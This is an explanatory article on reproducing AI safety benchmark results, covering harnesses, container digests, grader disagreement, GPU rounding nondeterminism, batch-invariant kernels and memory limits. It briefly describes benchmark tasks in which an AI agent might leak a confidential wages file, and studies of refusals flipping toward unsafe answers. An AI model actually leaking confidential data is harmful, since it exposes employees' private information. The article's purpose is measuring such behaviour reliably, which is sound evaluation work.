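# Reproducible open-source safety benchmarks: fixed hardware, containers and public raw results

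## The parts of a benchmark run and what it means to repeat one

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures how often an AI system does something harmful, such as leaking a confidential file or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The result is usually a percentage, which companies publish when they release a model and which customers, researchers and governments read. Readers outside the company can rely on that number only as far as somebody else can check it, by running the test again or at least rescoring the saved results. A reproducible open-source benchmark allows both checks because its tasks, the program that runs them, a description of the machine and the raw results are all public.

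Many published scores come with much less. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes the case that prompted the study. A paper and a blog post reported scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, for nominally the same model from the same provider. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still could not tell which score to cite. One report had used the benchmark's official agent loop (the program that gives the model its task and carries out its commands), and the other had used a custom one. Somebody had also moved the official loop's version label in the meantime, so it was unclear which official version the first report meant.

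The loop alone could account for a gap of that size. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching this program changes GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Whether it caused the gap here can't be determined from the two reports. SWE-bench Verified is a fairly simple case because ordinary software tests do the scoring, and safety tests tend to have more parts that can differ.

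### One task, from prompt to score

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) contains 356 tasks that place an AI agent, meaning a model with tools, in a simulated workplace. In the task *leak-wages*, the agent has to move company documents to ownCloud, a file-sharing website. One document lists employees' wages and is confidential, so a safe agent uploads only the others.

During a run, a program called the harness prompts the model, gives it tools, enforces limits and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "evaluation harness", which runs and scores the tasks, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, which wraps the model and lets it act. Both can affect a score, and here "harness" covers both. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built their harness on OpenHands, an open-source platform for agents.

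The run starts with a prompt. In the sample runs from OpenAgentSafety, the first message is an instruction to complete the task described in a certain file, which the agent then opens. Someone who rewrites the harness may word this message differently or put other standing instructions before it. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, and found four different prompt templates. The default temperature, which sets how random the choice of each next word is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures with one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance on so few questions. Epoch AI warns that changing the prompt can matter much more for agents.

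The prompt goes to a model server, the machine and software that compute the reply. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own server. A hosted model is reachable only through its provider's service, so someone repeating the run has to use whichever version the provider currently serves. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that providers change which model a name refers to without announcing it, so "gpt-4o" in two papers written six months apart may refer to two different models. Open weights remove that problem, but the server can still affect the score. Epoch AI found that the same open-weight model scored differently depending on which company served it, in some cases because the company cut answers short and in one because a setting for the amount of reasoning never reached the model. The server's graphics processors run GPU kernels, small programs that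 each do one calculation, such as a matrix multiplication. A different processor or kernel version can round numbers differently.

The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a request that the harness run a command or open a web page. An agent working on *leak-wages* has to find the documents and log in to ownCloud before it can upload anything. The harness adds the result of each call to the next prompt, so a small early difference can make two attempts diverge. Other tasks in the set add a simulated colleague played by a second model, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes runs vary more.

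The harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is usually a virtual machine or a container. OpenAgentSafety uses containers, which are isolated processes with their own files and network settings. A container starts from a container image, a stored snapshot of files. Each OpenAgentSafety task has its own image, which holds the task description, the working files and a grading script. A local copy of ownCloud is used instead of the real site. Someone who fetches an image by a tag such as "latest" may get different files from those used in the original run, because maintainers can move a tag to new contents. An image digest always identifies the same contents because it is a cryptographic hash of them. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave an image digest.

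A digest identifies the container image but doesn't specify the machine that runs it. Container software reserves memory and sets a hard limit, and Anthropic points out that a momentary spike over the limit can kill a container that would otherwise have succeeded. A score therefore needs a hardware baseline, which states the processor, memory, graphics processor and time limits used to obtain it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that they rented three Amazon machines of a named type, each with 300 GB of storage and no graphics processor, and that each model took 24 to 30 hours.

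A container also shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes and devices. Two people can therefore start the same image, with the same digest, on different kernels. This difference could decide the result of a task about breaking out of the sandbox, though it will hardly matter for one about copying documents to a website.

During the attempt, the harness writes a transcript, which is the full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. A re-run produces new model outputs, while a regrade scores the saved ones again, which is cheaper. Authors who want to allow both publish an evidence bundle, which contains the transcripts, configuration records and grader outputs behind a score, along with checksums that reveal any later change to the files. Transcripts alone are not always enough for a regrade, for reasons covered under the next step.

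The grader, which can be code, a model or a person, turns the recorded output into a verdict. OpenAgentSafety uses both code and a model. A Python script inspects the files and websites as the agent left them and returns 1 if the unsafe outcome occurred, so rerunning the script requires that final state as well as the transcript. GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and chooses among four labels: the agent never reached the unsafe point, it behaved safely, it began the unsafe act, or it completed it.

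The two graders can differ widely. Among attempts that reached the unsafe point, the script counted GPT-4o as unsafe in 32.64% and the model judge in 65.80%, partly because the script misses unsafe actions that failed. Both graders gave 49.06% for Claude Sonnet 4, but in about 15% of attempts the script found damage where the judge found none. In a sample of GPT-4o's transcripts, human experts labelled 71.7% unsafe, while the model judge, GPT-4.1, labelled only 35.9% unsafe. Someone who repeats the grading with a different judge may get quite a different rate from the same transcripts.

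The last step, calculating the unsafe rate, also involves choices. When GPT-4o attempted *leak-wages*, it withheld the wages document but had trouble logging in, so it uploaded nothing. The paper lists this attempt as safe, but it could also be counted as void. For each of the seven models tested, the judge classified between 35% and 49% of attempts as never reaching the unsafe point, and the headline rates exclude those attempts. By the headline rates, DeepSeek-R1 is unsafe more often than GPT-5 (62.78% against 52.58%). When all tasks are counted, the order reverses (32.10% against 34.30%), although the transcripts and labels are the same.

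### Who repeats the run, and with what

People use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has a separate word for each. *Repeatability* means that the same team gets the result again with the same setup. *KheOps* (Rosendo, Simonin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the wording for computing, "a researcher can reliably repeat their own computation". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines the other two. A result is *reproduced* when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and *replicated* when a different team obtains it using "artifacts which they develop completely independently". All three definitions require agreement "with stated precision", so a result can't be reproduced in ACM's sense unless its authors say how closely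 a new result must match it.

These definitions are from version 1.1, dated August 2020, on which ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, still bases its own badges. Older papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, as ACM did until May 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences.

*leak-wages* would be repeatable if the original team ran its images again and got the same rate of unsafe behaviour. It would be reproducible if another team downloaded those images and got that rate. To replicate the result, another team would have to build its own office, with its own confidential file and grading script. A successful replication is stronger evidence about the model, because it shows that the finding does not depend on one team's code. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because it has far more possible causes than a failed reproduction.

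Actual re-runs often fall between ACM's definitions of reproduction and replication, so a list of what the second team reused is more useful than the label. Epoch AI runs GPQA-Diamond on a lightly modified version of a shared public implementation, but wrote its own for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Rosendo and colleagues give ACM's definitions, then use "replicability" for when readers run the original materials on other machines, which doesn't exactly fit either definition.

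*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) quotes a definition of repeatability from measurement science that resembles ACM's but also requires the repeated measurements to fall within "a short period of time". This condition matters for hosted models because the same team using the same files may be measuring a different model half a year later.

### What has to come out the same

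*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards of agreement. The strictest is bitwise replay, where a second run produces exactly the same tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to change as long as the task score stays within a set tolerance. Statistical reproducibility requires only that overall results agree within a declared interval across repeated runs. Bitwise replay is suited to finding a bug or reconstructing an incident. The statistical standard is the natural one for a published rate of unsafe behaviour, and whoever publishes the rate has to state the interval before anyone re-runs the test.

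That interval can be wide. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-using tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two runs will differ by ten or more points about one time in five. The scores varied partly because the model took different paths through the tasks and partly because the grader wrote new scoring criteria each time.

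*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measures how much the grader alone changes results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a model judges written answers. Repeating the judging unchanged, on the same prompts and answers, moved the total by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. Whether the repeat counts as successful therefore depends on whether the standard is the overall score or the verdict on each item. Anyone who wants to know whether a model leaks wage files, rather than how it does on average, needs the per-item standard.

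### Two senses of telemetry

"Telemetry" primarily means data that software sends back to its maker while it runs, such as crash reports or records of which features people use. A harness or tool that sends telemetry during a benchmark run makes network connections that the transcript may not show, and may send out the tasks or answers.

The word also covers the private usage records that a company builds from such data. Companies have good reason to study these records. Anthropic uses production monitoring alongside automated tests that involve no real users. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends using real conversations to check whether invented test prompts resemble actual use, but acknowledges that privacy and transparency limit this.

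Suppose a company announces that its agent exposed a confidential file in one of every million work sessions. Outsiders have no transcripts to regrade, and they can't re-run the sessions, which were real people's work. They also can't see which sessions the company left out or what it counted as exposure. The announcement may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. A benchmark like OpenAgentSafety avoids this problem because its office is fictional, so its creators can publish everything, including the wages file.

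### Repeatable and still wrong

Repeating a benchmark run tests its precision. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, use the definitions from measurement science, where precision is the stability of repeated measurements and accuracy is their closeness to the true value. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is precise but inaccurate. Re-running a benchmark also can't establish its validity, which is whether the score measures what the benchmark is named for.

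In a small example from outside safety, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks language models on extracting the structure of a prompt, first by how consistently they give the same answer and then by how often the answer is right. The rankings differ, and the more consistent of two Mistral models was the less accurate one.

Safety benchmarks often measure something far removed from what they are named for. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" in which researchers first reduce safety to a set of scenarios, then reduce the scenarios to outputs and numbers. For example, *leak-wages* reduces care with confidential information to one upload to one website, then to a script that checks whether the upload happened. An agent that can't log in will pass this check every time, on any machine.

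Benchmarks labelled "safety" may also measure different things. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks to see whether the four ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so they found no evidence of agreement. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and these covered three kinds of risk, so each may have measured something real. Still, a customer who picks a model by its rank on one of them would learn little about how it does on the other three, even if other laboratories could reproduce that rank.

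## Fixing the model: weights, number formats and graphics processors

An open-weight model seems the easiest part of a benchmark run to fix, because its parameters, or weights, are files, and two people can compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that they have the same ones. They can also switch off deliberate randomness. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a server normally draws the next token at random, favouring those with high scores. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. The same weights and prompt should then produce the same text.

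Running the same model on the same prompts often doesn't produce the same answers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic study of this problem, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in twelve set-ups. These combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The weights, prompts and greedy decoding stayed the same. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding caused more than 90% of one model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to differ between set-ups.

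### Rounding and the order of addition

BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits of each number. That is enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 it can hold only the even ones. Suppose a processor has to add 256, 1 and 1. If it starts with 256 + 1, the exact answer is 257, which BF16 cannot hold. The standard rule for a number halfway between two neighbours rounds this one down to 256, and adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If the processor adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and then 258:

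(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits and gives 258 either way. It still rounds, but at a much less significant digit: Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders and got FP32 results that differed in the last place. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps eleven binary digits, so its precision is between that of the other two.

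GPU kernels usually keep a running total in a wider format than BF16 and round it when they store the result, so a single error is smaller than in this example. But running a model produces many of them, because most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each output is the sum of thousands of products, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

### Why the order changes

A GPU contains many processing units that work at the same time. To keep them in use, a GPU kernel can split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the subtotals. Each way of splitting the sum adds the numbers in a different order. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces on the same inputs for six matrix shapes and got five different results for every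 shape.

The fastest number of pieces to split a sum into depends partly on the batch size. Splitting sums helps a server keep all its processing units busy when it has a single request, but is unnecessary when it has many. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows an example from a GPU kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The code sets the number of pieces by dividing a target amount of parallel work by a quantity proportional to the batch size. A request can therefore get a slightly different result when it shares the server than when it runs alone, even though the contents of the other requests never enter its calculation.

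Someone who sends a request to a shared server cannot control this, because the batch depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment. Horace He and others set out the argument in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they call this varying load the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying outputs. They add that it also affects services that run on other kinds of processor.

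Changing the type of GPU changes the order too, because different types have different numbers of processing units. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, one common rule split the same multiplication into 2 pieces on an NVIDIA A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. Tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix multiplication on these GPUs, also round intermediate results in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that vary between generations.

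Some software times several versions of a GPU kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest, which makes the choice even harder to predict. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine matrix shapes, it selected the same version on all three types of GPU for only three shapes. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the selected version for one shape.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs also have to combine their partial results. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two and, less intuitively, more in small batches than in large ones.

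A GPU that processes the same batch twice with the same software will normally produce identical numbers. Benchmark developers who run their test twice on their own machine and get the same text both times may mistakenly conclude that other people will get it too.

### When a different sum becomes a different word

Most rounding differences do not change the generated text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, and at a typical position in Cooper and colleagues' data, the top token led the second by 4 to 19 nats (units on a natural-logarithm scale). A gap of 0.1 nats makes the first token about 10% more probable than the second, and a gap of 4 nats makes it about 55 times as probable.

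A change of hardware flips a token when it raises the runner-up's score relative to the leader's by more than the gap between them. In one case reported by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, so it wrote "know". In another set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The gap in the first set-up was about 0.125 nats, which is also the median gap that Cooper and colleagues measured at the points where BF16 texts first diverged. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can close the gap for scores of that size.

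After a flip, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave a model 350 requests one at a time, then sent the same requests to a busy server. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, most pairs never matched again for more than a few tokens.

Cooper and colleagues use this mechanism to estimate how often a change of GPU flips a token. Gaps below 0.1 nats are rare and fairly evenly spread, so the share of positions with a gap smaller than *x* is about ρ*x*, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. With BF16, moving to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats. If ρ is 0.1, about 0.6% of positions have a gap smaller than that. Half of all shifts widen the gap, which leaves a flip probability *p* of about 0.003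 per token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018 nats, and the same steps give a *p* of about 0.000001.

A text of *L* tokens stays the same only if none of its tokens flips, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*L*. The probability that the text diverges is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

For a text of 1,000 tokens, BF16 gives 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. With 32-bit arithmetic the result is 1 − 0.999999^1000, or about 0.1%. Length matters a great deal:

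| Length of text | BF16 (*p* = 0.003) | 32-bit arithmetic (*p* = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 26% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | almost 100% | 1% |

These figures are rough because they use one typical shift for every token. Cooper and colleagues' full version averages over all the shifts they measured, but it still assumes that the size of the shift is unrelated to the size of the gap. They compared its predictions with measured divergence rates from 0.08% to 100%, and the median ratio of predicted to measured was 1.5. Benchmark developers can therefore use it to estimate whether one transcript in a thousand will diverge or nearly all of them. The estimate also implies that no number format is precise enough to rule flips out, because rounding errors a tenth as large still cause about a tenth as many flips.

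The size of the shift seems to depend little on the model. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities for four models on three types of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei processor while varying the rest of the batch. The probabilities shifted by similar amounts in every case. Those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly shifted at all. A model that is nearly certain of each word, or that writes short answers, should therefore diverge less often. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how exposed a benchmark is to these shifts, without many repeat runs.

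### Results on three types of GPU

Cooper and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical software. They used greedy decoding on three mathematics benchmarks and the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond. With BF16, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of the problems in each benchmark. The texts diverged after 65 to 208 tokens on average. Even on a single GPU, repeat runs differed in up to 25% of comparisons, because requests had fallen into different batches.

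With 32-bit arithmetic, at most 0.51% of problems diverged between GPUs in any of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none diverged in seven of them. On GPQA-Diamond, 0.51% is one question out of 198. When Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition, divergence disappeared in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, one mathematics problem still diverged because two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

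Different text does not always change the score. Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across their twelve set-ups. With BF16, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, but only 1.04 on MATH500. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, whereas many of the changes cancel out across MATH500's 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 on MATH500. Models that answered without long reasoning varied less, by under two points on AIME'24 even with BF16.

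Answer length can change as well. On AIME'24 with BF16, the same DeepSeek model's answers to a given problem varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. If a benchmark limits answer length, an answer that fits within the limit on one GPU may exceed it on another.

Agent benchmarks such as OpenAgentSafety also involve long texts, so with BF16 nearly every attempt is likely to diverge somewhere. An agent that words a note differently may still upload the same files, but one that opens a different folder may never find them.

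### The date in the prompt

An unnoticed change in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. A harness normally passes its messages through a chat template, which adds the markers and standing text a model expects. The template for Llama 3.2, one of the models in Cooper and colleagues' tests, also inserts the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt, although nobody had changed a setting. This made up to 37.6% of the problems appear to diverge between GPUs in cases where none would have diverged with identical prompts.

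The error also made repeat runs on the same GPU look unstable, and it affected the corrected system as much as the ordinary one. Cooper and colleagues fixed it by setting the date to a constant. Anyone comparing two runs should therefore check the rendered prompt, the exact text the model receives after the template is applied, before looking for a hardware cause.

### Remedies and their costs

Processing one request at a time would remove the effect of batch size, but it would leave much of the GPU idle. Batch-invariant GPU kernels allow normal batches by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch. Bao and colleagues define batch invariance strictly, requiring an input to give bit-for-bit identical output regardless of the batch's size, its other contents and the input's position in it. Two widely used open-source model servers, vLLM and SGLang, offer batch invariance as a setting.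 According to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's setting works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware.

Gond and colleagues found that the setting reduced SGLang's throughput by 24% to 36%, so a ten-hour benchmark run would take 13 to 16 hours. The slowdown is greater when a benchmark shares a server with other work. In one test, eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, all of them had to use the slower GPU kernels, and the total fell to 415.

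The GPU kernels also have to actually be invariant, meaning that a result stays identical when the batch changes. AI agents now write some of these kernels. Bao and colleagues examined 83 released examples for which this property matters and confirmed violations in 19. Ordinary tests can miss this fault because they check only that a result is close to a reference value.

Arithmetic in 32 bits (FP32) lets the order of addition vary but makes the rounding errors so small that they seldom change a token, even between types of GPU. Yuan and colleagues report that using FP32 throughout doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, saves memory by storing most of the weights in BF16 and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication.

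A server described as using 32-bit arithmetic may not do so. Recent NVIDIA GPUs often carry out "FP32" multiplication in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to about the precision of FP16. Cooper and colleagues switched TF32 off in PyTorch, the main software library for running models, but GPU kernels written in another tool, Triton, kept using it. The team therefore had to set the precision separately for each operation.

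Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. Once a request has a set number of new tokens, such as 64, the server reruns the model on them in a batch of fixed shape, so the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the checked one and regenerates the rest. It also overwrites the intermediate values stored during the fast pass, since small errors there could affect later tokens. The check takes fairly little time because a model can process tokens it already has in parallel. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check, and in the test with eleven requests the total stayed at 911 tokens a second.

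Batch-invariant GPU kernels and LLM-42 make output repeatable only when the GPU type stays the same. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to produce the same output across GPU types. It stores weights in 16 bits and multiplies in 32 bits. The shape of the matrices alone determines how it splits each sum and the order in which it adds the subtotals. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead of tensor cores, because the ordinary units follow a published standard and so give the same bits on every type. ReproFuse does not yet fix the order of addition in attention and a few smaller operations, and in the tests, output still diverged on one problem because of attention.

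| Remedy | Differences that remain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant GPU kernels | None on one type of GPU; other types can differ | 24–36% less throughput on SGLang (Gond and colleagues) |
| FP32 throughout | 2.2% of one model's MATH500 answers across twelve set-ups (Yuan and colleagues) | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | At most 0.51% of problems between types of GPU (Cooper and colleagues) | 34% less memory than FP32 throughout, but still slow |
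| LLM-42 | None on one type of GPU; other types can differ | Up to 11% of tokens generated twice, in the worst workload |
| ReproFuse | At most 0.08% of problems between types of GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast; multiplication 2.4 to 5.6 times slower than with TF32 |

For most benchmark authors, the batch-invariant setting is probably the best trade-off. It takes one line of configuration, and running a third slower is usually acceptable for a benchmark. It won't help someone with a different GPU, for whom 32-bit arithmetic is more useful. There is less evidence for either option on large models. Yuan and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, and Cooper and colleagues ran everything on single GPUs from one manufacturer.

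### How far safety scores move

Many safety benchmarks count refusals. A model usually makes clear within a sentence or two whether it is refusing, so a changed token could alter the verdict at fewer points than in a long mathematical solution. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size still changes refusals.

In the first experiment, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered harmful requests and ordinary test questions at different batch sizes with greedy decoding. An automatic grader recorded a changed verdict on 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the ordinary ones, which suggested that safety behaviour was especially fragile. A reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and judged 17 to be real. The other 46 were grading errors, such as cases where the model refused both times in different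 words. The corrected rate was about 0.16% of the full set. That correction rests on one person's judgement, but it suggests that most of the apparent effect of batching came from grading errors.

A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety items to change more than ordinary ones. The rate for safety items ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. Automatic pattern-matching produced these verdicts without the same manual review, so the true rates may be much lower. The best predictor of how often a model's safety verdict changed was how often its text changed at all between batch sizes, with a correlation of 0.91. Kadadekar found no sign that the safety training method made a difference, though 15 models are too few to rule it out.

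To find the cause, Kadadekar took 55 items whose verdicts had changed earlier and ran them again on an H100. With the standard vLLM server, 22 of the verdicts changed again. With batch-invariant GPU kernels, no verdicts changed and every text was identical. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the changes on that server. The experiment used only items that had already proved unstable, so 22 in 55 is not a general rate for refusals.

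Another experiment tested whether verdicts depend on which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 verdicts that changed, 28 moved towards the unsafe answer, though this is a small number of cases. The server's records confirmed that the requests had run together in only 22% of cases.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026), an audit of six benchmarks, compared a model's scores on two GPUs. The model receives a photograph and a request and labels the situation SAFE or UNSAFE. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Before scoring 130 cases on both a laptop GPU and a data-centre GPU, an NVIDIA L4, Barrios and Barrios predicted in writing that at least 95% of the scores would agree within 0.05. Only 37% to 41% did.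 The largest difference was 0.375, enough to move a case from a 50% probability of UNSAFE to 59%.

Even so, the labels matched in 128 of the 130 cases. Barrios and Barrios also compared the two GPUs on the summary measure AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. On a benchmark of 1,200 cases, it differed by at most 0.001. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning had a far larger effect, with one model's AUROC ranging from 0.800 to 0.859 across four wordings. Authors who publish individual scores should therefore measure the difference between two GPUs before setting a tolerance. With a limit of 0.05 per score, most of this re-run would have failed, although it supported the same conclusions.

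Many people run open-weight models in quantized form, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save memory. Kadadekar reports that, in related studies on the same equipment, quantization affected behaviour much more than batching did, and recommends testing quantization first. A safety score for the original weights may therefore not hold for a quantized copy, even if both have the same name.

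### What to record

A stranger who wants to rebuild the model's side of a run needs six pieces of information:

- A hash of the weight files. A model's name may cover several uploads and quantized copies. Barrios and Barrios give a version code beside the name of each model they tested.
- The number format, both for storing the weights and for the arithmetic. The code is a better guide than the description: Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast's released code kept the model's final layer in 32 bits, although its description said 16.
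- The version of the server software and of the libraries that supply its GPU kernels. Kadadekar, for instance, names vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0 and Triton 3.6.0.
- The type and number of GPUs.
- The batch setting, which includes the maximum batch size, whether other work shared the server and whether batch-invariant GPU kernels were on.
- The rendered prompt, with any date that the template inserted.

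If the server samples tokens at random, the record should also include the temperature and the seed. Someone who tests a hosted model can record very little of this information, since the provider controls the weights and the hardware.

If a second team runs an open-weight model and gets different text from the first team, it can compare the two teams' records line by line, starting with the prompt because that is easiest to check. If the prompts match, the second team can rerun a few dozen items with batch-invariant GPU kernels at two batch sizes. Any remaining difference between the two teams' texts must then come from something other than the batch, such as the weights, the number format or the type of GPU.

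## Fixing the machine: processor, memory and time limits

When a benchmark only asks a model questions, the harness just sends prompts and stores replies, so it runs as well on an ordinary laptop as on a large server. The machine that computes the replies can still affect the score through the rounding differences described above. An agent's score also depends on the machine that hosts its sandbox, where it installs software, compiles programs and runs tests. Any of these steps can fail if memory or time runs out.

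In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory and processor use of a coding agent every second during 144 attempts at programming tasks, with no limits set. The agent program itself needed about 185 MB. Running tests or installing packages pushed memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two at a time. The most extreme peak was 4,060 MB, against an average of 264 MB. The processor was mostly idle, averaging at most 13% of one core, so an agent like this is more likely to run out of memory than processing power. Its needs are also hard to predict. Three attempts at one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

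### Guaranteed memory and the ceiling

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines, calls a container's guaranteed memory its request and its maximum memory its limit. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the system uses the request to choose a machine for the container and enforces the limit while the container runs.

Kubernetes on AWS's *Container resource limits* explains that the operating-system kernel kills a process that reaches its memory limit, whereas a processor limit only restricts its computing time. A container short of processing power therefore runs slowly, and its task fails only if it runs out of time.

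Two testers can both truthfully report that they gave a task 2 GB of memory and still get different results. Suppose a benchmark specifies 2 GB, and the agent begins by installing a statistics package that needs 3 GB for two seconds and less than 1 GB afterwards. One tester sets both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling to 2 GB, so the operating-system kernel kills the installation and the attempt fails before the agent has written any code. The other guarantees 2 GB but sets the ceiling at 6 GB, so the installation briefly uses spare memory on the host and the agent carries on.

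The second tester's method relies on the host having spare memory. A 64 GB machine can hold 32 containers with 2 GB guaranteed to each, but if many of them burst above 2 GB at the same time, the machine can run out of memory. The number of containers running at once is therefore part of the hardware baseline.

A processor with more cores can also cause a memory failure, because some build tools start more parallel jobs when they detect more cores, and each job needs memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called *caffe-cifar-10* in which parallel builds ran out of memory until the AI company Z.ai capped the number of visible cores.

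### One model under six resource settings

The best measurement of these effects comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced it along with Harbor, the harness that runs it. Entries on the official leaderboard must keep each task's time, processor, memory and storage limits (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026), but two testers can enforce the same limits differently.

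Anthropic discovered the problem when its own scores did not match the leaderboard's, as Gian Segato described in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system used each task's stated resources as both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

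Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the stated resources to no ceiling at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The main results were:

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated resources | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the stated resources | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (*p* = 0.40) |
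| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

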